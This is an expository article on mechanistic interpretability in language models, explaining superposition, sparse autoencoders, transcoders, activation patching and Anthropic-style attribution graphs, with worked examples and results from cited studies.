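# Transcoders, circuits and symbolic rules: what circuit analysis recovers from a language model and what it leaves unexplained

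## How a transformer computes, and what circuit analysis looks for

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. Training produces these internal steps by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well, and it leaves no record of what any weight is for. Circuit analysis is the branch of the field that looks for a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Much of the recent work on language models uses transcoders, which are sparse, readable substitutes for the parts of a network that are hardest to read. With them, researchers can trace what produced one output on one prompt. Researchers have found it hard to get from such a trace to a symbolic behavioural rule, which is a finite statement, in terms people can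 name, of what the model outputs across a whole domain of prompts.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model maps each token to a long vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Normalising the scores gives probabilities for the next token. To generate more than one token, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again.

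Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Write $x$ for the vector at one token position. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

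The plus signs matter most here. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector and leaves the rest in place, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier sublayers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: a sublayer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding to it. A component in layer 2 can therefore pass information straight to one in layer 20, and multiplying the weights with which the early component writes by the weights with which the late one reads gives the strength of that direct connection. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before each read, so the accounting is exact only up to a scale factor.)

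Attention is the only place where information moves between token positions. It runs in parallel units called heads; GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A head's computation splits into two parts that one can study separately. The query-key part (QK) determines where the head looks. For a position $i$ it scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$ as $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The output-value part (OV) determines what the head copies from the places it looks at. The head adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

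$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Sawant and Krejčí's (2026) review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* illustrates the split with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the QK part puts most of its weight on "Sally", the token that followed the first "Aunt". The OV part then copies "Sally" into the stream at the current position, which raises the logit for "Sally". Heads that do this are called induction heads. Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers, because an earlier head has to mark "Sally" as the token after "Aunt".

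The split between the QK and OV parts limits what a head can express. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK part can only make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV part can only make "mind" and "bay" more likely when the head attends to "keep". Neither part has access to all three words at once. The researchers found this flaw, and many like it, by examining the weights. They also used the split in a technique that later methods depend on, which is to record a model's attention weights on a prompt, hold them fixed, and run the model again. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens and can be broken down term by term.

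MLP sublayers do not allow this. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The MLP then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Because of the nonlinearity, the effect of one input on the output depends on the other inputs. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and called the omission a major weakness.

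### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking at what makes each neuron in an MLP fire can show what that neuron detects, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. They supported this interpretation with seven kinds of evidence, including a curve detector whose weights they set by hand. The same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

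Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are the norm in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In circuit analysis, this ambiguity multiplies across connections. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

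The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, almost at right angles to the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks trained to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were often active, but stored more of them in overlapping directions when each was rarely active.

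The simplest of these arrangements stores two features in one dimension, the first pointing up and the second down. If only the first is active, at strength 0.8, the stored value is +0.8. Reading upwards gives 0.8 and reading downwards gives −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network recovers both features correctly. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. This is an extreme case of interference, but it does little harm as long as the two features seldom occur together.

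Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires only for feature A, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires for A or B. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition. They had also tried training language models with very sparse activations and still got polysemantic neurons. This persuaded them to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

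### Sparse autoencoders and features

The tool they used is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of the $i$-th dictionary unit, $d_i$ is its direction, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$. The penalty pushes most units to zero on any given input. Without it the task would have no definite answer, since there are endless ways to write a short vector as a combination of a much larger number of directions.

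Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 units in detail. They argue that most of these units are far easier to describe than the neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

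Circuit researchers now usually use "feature" to mean a unit of such a dictionary. A feature is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one describable thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues could not settle on a definition of "feature" and offered three working ones. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether a model is composed of features in some deep sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

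### Circuits, and how to test a claim about one

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Others use coarser parts, such as attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. These heads account for most of the model's ability to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers chose this task partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from both occurrences of it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

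How well the model appears to follow the procedure depends on the scoring method. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reran the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The most likely reason for the gap is that ranking above one other name is easier than ranking above every other token in the vocabulary.

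Researchers support causal claims by changing something inside the model and observing the effect on the output. Showing that a head attends to "Mary" is not enough to establish that the output depends on that attention.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may rely on its average output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head carries but keeps the information that it carries a name. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do not move the name to the output began to do so. A small drop after an ablation can therefore mean either that the component hardly matters or that other components compensated for its loss.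 The compensation tends to be partial. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which it restored about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation because it replaces an activation with one from another prompt. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda would run "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They would then run the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of its counterpart and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so the patch leaves the processing of those shared features unchanged, whereas ablating the same activation would disturb it too. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel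 Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

The direction of the swap also affects the result. If a behaviour needs two components together, pasting a good activation for only one of them into a failing run changes nothing, because the other is still wrong. Pasting a bad activation for either one into a successful run breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the first kind of swap as a test of whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and the second as a test of whether it is necessary.

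Steering turns a feature up or down without changing the prompt. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that turning this feature up made the model's replies centre on the bridge. Willison, in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked the altered model to suggest a name for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". These results are good evidence that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the intervention used a tenfold activation, and that by Anthropic's automated scoring, the median text on which the feature is active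 has nothing to do with the bridge.

### One prompt and all prompts

Patching results hold for the prompts a researcher has chosen, and Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that the results do not support claims about the model's behaviour on other prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example. Suppose patching on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to activate. English surnames might also activate the later feature, and on some inputs the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later one is inactive. A single input cannot rule out either possibility, and averaging over many inputs obscures what happened on each.

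*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how an 18-layer model completes the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". We could describe what the model does by listing the features active on that prompt. In the dictionary trained for the paper, roughly a hundred features are active at each token position. They include features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", features for being inside an acronym, and features that promote particular letters in particular places. We could also state a general rule that, given a title of several words and an open bracket, the model fills the bracket with the words' initials. Unlike the list, which describes one prompt, the rule covers every such title, including those nobody has run the model on, and one wrong completion would count against it. How can we get from the list to the rule, and how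 can we know that the rule is true of the model?

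## Transcoders: a sparse substitute for an MLP layer

A general rule about a model has to rest on connections that hold on every prompt, and these are hardest to find in the MLPs. A researcher can train one sparse autoencoder on the vectors entering an MLP and another on the vectors leaving it. Both give readable features, but neither describes how the MLP computes the second set from the first. In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues introduced a method for tracing circuits with a transcoder instead, a wide, sparsely active network trained to approximate the MLP's output from its input.

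### Tracing autoencoder features through an MLP

Let $z$ be the activation of a feature before the MLP, $y$ the MLP's output, and $z'$ the activation of a feature after it. A standard estimate of how much the first feature contributes to the second multiplies its activation by a gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The activation $z$ should change from prompt to prompt. The problem is that $\partial y/\partial z$ also changes, because it depends on which neurons are above their thresholds, which in turn depends on the rest of the vector.

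A single neuron shows this. Suppose it computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. On a prompt with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the sum is negative, so the output is zero and a small change in $a$ doesn't affect it. On a prompt with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the output is 0.5, and any increase in $a$ raises it by the same amount. The connection from the first feature therefore has strength 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. An average over many prompts would fall between these values and be wrong for both prompts.

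A real autoencoder feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own threshold, so finding the general connection would require tracking all of them. Activation patching doesn't solve this problem, because it measures an effect on only one run of the model.

### What a transcoder computes

For a vector $x$ entering the MLP, a transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

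Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the dot product of this row with $x$, plus an offset, determines how active the feature is. Its decoder vector is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The transcoder's output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

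The first term is the squared error between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. The second is the same sparsity penalty that sparse autoencoders use. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the transcoder's output less accurate.

A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder and the same loss, except that the target is $\text{MLP}(x)$ instead of $x$. The encoder and decoder vectors of an autoencoder feature both apply to the same place in the network. In a transcoder, a feature's encoder vector picks out a pattern in the MLP's input, and its decoder vector is what the layer adds to the residual stream when that pattern is present. A transcoder can also replace the MLP in the running model, which an autoencoder trained on the MLP's output cannot do because it needs the MLP to run first.

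A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer and is just as nonlinear as the original, but it is much wider and has few units active at once. For GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 24,576 features, against the 3,072 neurons of the MLP it imitates. They also trained transcoders on two models from the open Pythia family, so their tests covered models with about 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Two short earlier proposals had described the idea, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", but had not explored it in detail. Transcoders have since grown larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies the Qwen-3 models using transcoders that have 163,840 features each.

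### Separating the prompt from the weights

Transcoders are useful because the contribution of one feature to another splits into a factor that depends on the prompt and a factor that does not. A feature in some later layer, with encoder vector $f'_{\text{enc}}$ and offset $b'$, has activation $\text{ReLU}(f'_{\text{enc}} \cdot x' + b')$, where $x'$ is the residual stream just before that layer's MLP. If the feature is active, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the activation is the dot product $f'_{\text{enc}} \cdot x'$ plus the constant $b'$, which we set aside.

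The residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier sublayers have written to it, so this dot product is a sum as well, with one term per sublayer. The term for an earlier MLP is $f'_{\text{enc}} \cdot \text{MLP}(x)$. Putting that MLP's transcoder in its place (and leaving out the transcoder's constant offset) gives

$$f'_{\text{enc}} \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i \underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \; \underbrace{\big(f_{\text{dec},i} \cdot f'_{\text{enc}}\big)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

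Each term of the sum is the contribution of one earlier feature. Suppose the earlier feature has activation 3.0 and decoder vector $(0.5,\ 0.2)$, and the later feature has encoder vector $(0.8,\ -0.1)$. The dot product is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.1) = 0.38$, so the contribution is $3.0 \times 0.38 = 1.14$. On a prompt where the earlier feature has activation 1.0, it contributes 0.38, and where it is inactive, it contributes nothing. The factor 0.38, which researchers call a virtual weight, is the same on every prompt. The MLP's nonlinearity is now contained in $z_i(x)$, a single number per feature that one can read off on any prompt.

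With the fixed factors, a researcher can look for other inputs that might activate a feature without having to think of the right prompt. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a layer-6 feature whose strongest connections from layer 0 came from two surname features. One responds to eastern European name endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", and the other to English names such as Burnett and Hawkins. This is the problem they had worried about with Polish and English surnames, since patching on a prompt with a Polish name would have revealed only the first connection.

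The formula assumes that the transcoder imitates the MLP well, and it treats layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which has to be estimated from the activations. It also assumes that the later feature is active. This assumption matters most for anyone hoping to state a rule, because a contribution of 1.14 activates the later feature only if the other contributions and the offset add up to more than −1.14. The virtual weight gives the direction and strength of one feature's effect on another, but whether that effect is enough to activate the later feature depends on the prompt. Some large virtual weights never have any effect because the two features are never active on the same text, which is another form of interference.

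So far both features belong to the same token. To carry information between tokens, the method goes through the OV part of an attention head. The contribution of the stream $x_s$ at an earlier token $s$ to a feature at token $t$ is

$$A_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^T f'_{\text{enc}}\big) \cdot x_s$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight. The vector $W_{OV}^T f'_{\text{enc}}$ now plays the part of an encoder vector, and everything above applies to it. Dunefsky and colleagues record the attention weights on the prompt and hold them fixed, so their circuits show what a head copied and leave out why it attended to that token. To build a circuit they start from one feature, rank all earlier features, heads and embeddings by their contribution, keep the largest few, and repeat the step from each of those.

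### Identifying a feature without seeing its text

Virtual weights connect features to other features, but a chain of them has to end in something a person can recognise. De-embedding provides this by relating a feature to tokens in the vocabulary. If $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings, then $W_E^T f_{\text{enc}}$ lists how much each token's embedding would contribute directly to the feature. This list can be computed and sorted without any input text. For one layer-0 feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature responds mainly to Polish surnames. The label is slightly imprecise, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

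De-embeddings are most useful in layer 0, where many features respond to a single token. To interpret a feature in a higher layer, the researchers followed its virtual weights down to layer 0 and de-embedded the features they found there.

They then tested how much they could learn from these tools alone. They picked features at random from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each responded to without reading any of the text that activates it. They could use activations, token positions, circuits and anything computed from the weights. They avoided the text to prevent confirmation bias, because someone who has read the examples tends to pursue the parts of a circuit that fit them and overlook the parts that do not.

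For feature 355, they began with a prompt on which it was strongly active at token 37. Two of the main contributors at that token were layer-0 features that de-embedded to variants of the semicolon. Contributors at earlier tokens included a feature for an opening parenthesis (token 31), the layer-6 surname feature (token 35) and a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 (token 36). Together, these suggest an academic citation. On a second prompt, the top tokens of one contributing feature included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in citations, and only then looked at the text. Token 37 of the first prompt was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top examples also fitted the guess.

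The circuit contained no feature for the comma between name and year, which most of the examples have. To see whether this was an oversight, the researchers ran the model on the same citation with and without the comma. The feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so the comma hardly matters and leaving it out of the circuit was correct. But when they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activation fell to about 4.9 in both cases, less than half its original strength.

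They did nine such studies and counted five successes, two partial successes and two failures. (One success was a correct prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable.) In one study that fell short, on feature 235, the circuits pointed to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", such as "captured", but the examples contained only forms of "caught". Even that description was too broad. The feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball", so it responds to the participle and barely to the ordinary past tense. With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.5 and 9.0, so a rule based on the transcoders would have wrongly included the ordinary past tense.

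The guess for feature 9030 was too narrow. The researchers expected it to respond to biology as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. In the other failure, their guess fitted the texts that activated the feature most strongly but missed many that activated it more weakly. Nine features are too few to estimate a success rate, and the same people made and judged the guesses. But they made each guess before seeing the answer, which is not how most features are interpreted. They also applied the method to GPT-2 small's completion of a span of years with a later year, a behaviour with a known rule.

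### Readability and accuracy

A substitute is useful only if people can interpret its features and it does roughly what the MLP does. To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder for Pythia-410M and 50 from a sparse autoencoder trained on the inputs of the same MLP. They shuffled the features, looked at the passages that activated each one most, and recorded whether they could see a pattern, without knowing whether the feature came from the transcoder or the autoencoder. They rated 41 transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. For the autoencoder, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. The difference of three interpretable features could easily be chance. The gap was wider for interpretable features that respond to a particular token whatever the context, with 6 in the transcoder sample and 16 in the autoencoder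 sample.

Accuracy was measured by putting the transcoder into the model in place of the MLP layer and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. At equal sparsity, the transcoders matched or beat autoencoders trained on the MLP's output in all three models. However, the learning rate was tuned on the transcoders, so the autoencoders might have done better with their own tuning.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) later modified this result. It compared the two methods without human raters: one language model writes a description of a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Transcoder features scored clearly higher. However, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately than autoencoders.

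The remedy that Paulo and colleagues proposed is the skip transcoder, which has a second, linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features and makes the penalty in the loss unnecessary. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ reproduces the nearly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the sparse features only have to account for the rest. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, the skip path makes up the shortfall in reconstruction without lowering the interpretability scores.

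With the skip path, part of the layer's output comes from a dense matrix that no feature describes, a drawback that such scores do not measure. The path is linear, so contributions through it still factorise. Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit analysis, so their paper does not show how much of a circuit would pass through that matrix.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced a single MLP in Pythia-160M with a skip transcoder. The resulting errors raised the model's loss to roughly that of an earlier version trained on only a quarter of the data. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder with a language model, Llama 3 8B, which used a one-sentence description of each of the 32,768 features to predict how active that feature would be on a given text. With all the features predicted this way, the loss was about the same as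 with the MLP's output set to zero.

The descriptions failed mainly because they were not specific enough. Only 32 of the features are active on any token. A predictor that is right about 99% of the inactive features would still wrongly mark more than 300 of them as active. Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%, which means roughly 6,500 false activations per token. They rescaled the predictions to remove most of these, but this also removed many correct ones. A description can thus look right on the passages where a feature is most active and still be a poor statement of when the feature is active, which is what a behavioural rule needs.

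Errors also accumulate when transcoders replace every MLP at once. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) did this in a 410-million-parameter model that reads a cell as a list of gene names and predicts its type. The loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the MLPs instead raised it to 12.67. Of 20 features they sampled, 7 corresponded to particular genes or gene families. Most of the others responded to fragments of gene names, such as the "NN" in both TNNI3 and TNNC1.

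The losses can be far smaller. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports replacing all 12 MLPs in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and getting the same top answer as the original 90.2% of the time. Classification accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%. But the tests used a narrow set of icon images, and handling a small domain is easier than predicting arbitrary text.

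### A model whose true units are known

These measurements don't show whether a transcoder's features are the units the MLP uses. Different sets of features can reproduce the same outputs, and in an ordinary language model the correct features aren't known. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a model in which they are known, a five-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, which consists of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step lets only 8 be active on any token, so the MLP's output is always a sum of eight known vectors.

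Under this constraint the neurons became fairly readable. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted where the neuron was active 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to verbs of planning, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

Each neuron has a key vector, the input pattern that activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, of which 8 could be active at a time. They compared every true value vector with the closest vector in each learned dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder's decoder vectors and 0.465 for the autoencoder's. The transcoder's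 reconstruction error was also lower (0.01 versus 0.038).

The autoencoder did worse even though, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, it has the easier task of reproducing its own input. Their explanation is that an autoencoder can reach a low error with directions that are convenient for describing the outputs but that the MLP does not use. A transcoder has to predict the MLP's output from its input, which rules out many such shortcuts.

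A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder did not recover the true vectors. It fell short even with exactly the right number of features and the right sparsity, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. The match is still far better than chance, since the nearest of 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of roughly 0.24. The match was worse, at 0.564, for the key vectors, which determine when a feature is active.

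One possible objection is that the test favours the transcoder, since a TopK transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the setting suits the autoencoder too, because it could have learned the true value vectors as its dictionary. They also repeated the comparison with 4 and with 16 active features, and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, so that the forms no longer matched exactly. The transcoder scored higher every time; with 4 active features, for instance, its cosine was 0.661 and the autoencoder's was 0.378. An exact match in form therefore doesn't explain the transcoder's advantage, but in every variant the layer was still a wide, sparse sum and the dictionary had the correct width.

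An ordinary MLP is narrow and dense. According to the superposition hypothesis, its computation is also a sum of a few sparse units. The testbed assumes this, but it does show that if such units exist, imitating the computation is a better way to find them than compressing its output. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. They did not train a transcoder on that dense layer to see whether it would recover the original 8,192 sparse neurons, which would have been a test closer to the ordinary case. In ordinary models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are close copies of single MLP neurons.

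## Attribution graphs: tracing one output on one prompt

Dunefsky and colleagues built their circuits backwards from a feature they had chosen. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic extended the idea to a model's outputs. Their method starts from the token the model is about to produce and graphs the active features that contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues developed it on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

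### Features that write to many layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to reappear in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. One likely reason is that the vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so the model has to keep rewriting information at greater strength or later additions will outweigh it.

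A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do all of this rewriting. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one:

$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $z^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold above zero, below which the feature is off. The output of the layer-5 MLP, for example, is a sum over active features from layers 1 to 5. Training fits all the layers together by minimising

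$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh levels off, so a feature that is already strongly active pays almost nothing extra for becoming stronger.

The extra decoder vectors increase the compute needed for training, since a CLT for a model with $L$ layers has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. They still judged CLTs at least as compute-efficient as per-layer transcoders, because a CLT needs far fewer features to perform equally well.

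The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Its error was nearly twice as high even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active on each token.

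### The replacement model and its local version

A replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of every MLP output and computes attention as usual. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, as they do whenever transcoders replace every MLP, and the CLT was not trained on the resulting distorted inputs.

With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because easy tokens would have inflated the score. A replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of these less obvious tokens is a poor basis for explaining any particular output.

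The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and layer normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed. At every layer and token position, they also add a constant error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction. All the local replacement model's activations and output scores then match the original model's exactly.

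This match would be just as exact if the CLT had no active features, because the error terms would then supply the whole of every MLP's output. The match is therefore not evidence that the CLT is good. The CLT's quality depends on how much of the output comes through features and whether the original model computes it by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

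### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature at each token position, for each input token's embedding, for each error term, and for each of the likeliest output tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. If $s$ is a feature at layer $\ell_s$ and $t$ a feature at a later layer $\ell_t$, the edge is

$$E_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} f_{\text{enc},t} \cdot \big(J_{\ell}\, f_{\text{dec},s}^{\,\ell}\big)$$

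Here $f_{\text{dec},s}^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for layer $\ell$, and $f_{\text{enc},t}$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries a vector from where $s$ writes it to where $t$ reads it, summing over every route, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. Each head on a route multiplies the vector by its $W_{OV}$ and its recorded attention weight.

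Because attention and normalisation are fixed and the CLT has replaced the MLPs, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold in each feature. The input $h_t$ to that threshold is a plain sum of the edges into $t$:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

The sum includes embeddings and error nodes as well as features, so the graph exactly breaks down the input of every feature and every output score on this prompt.

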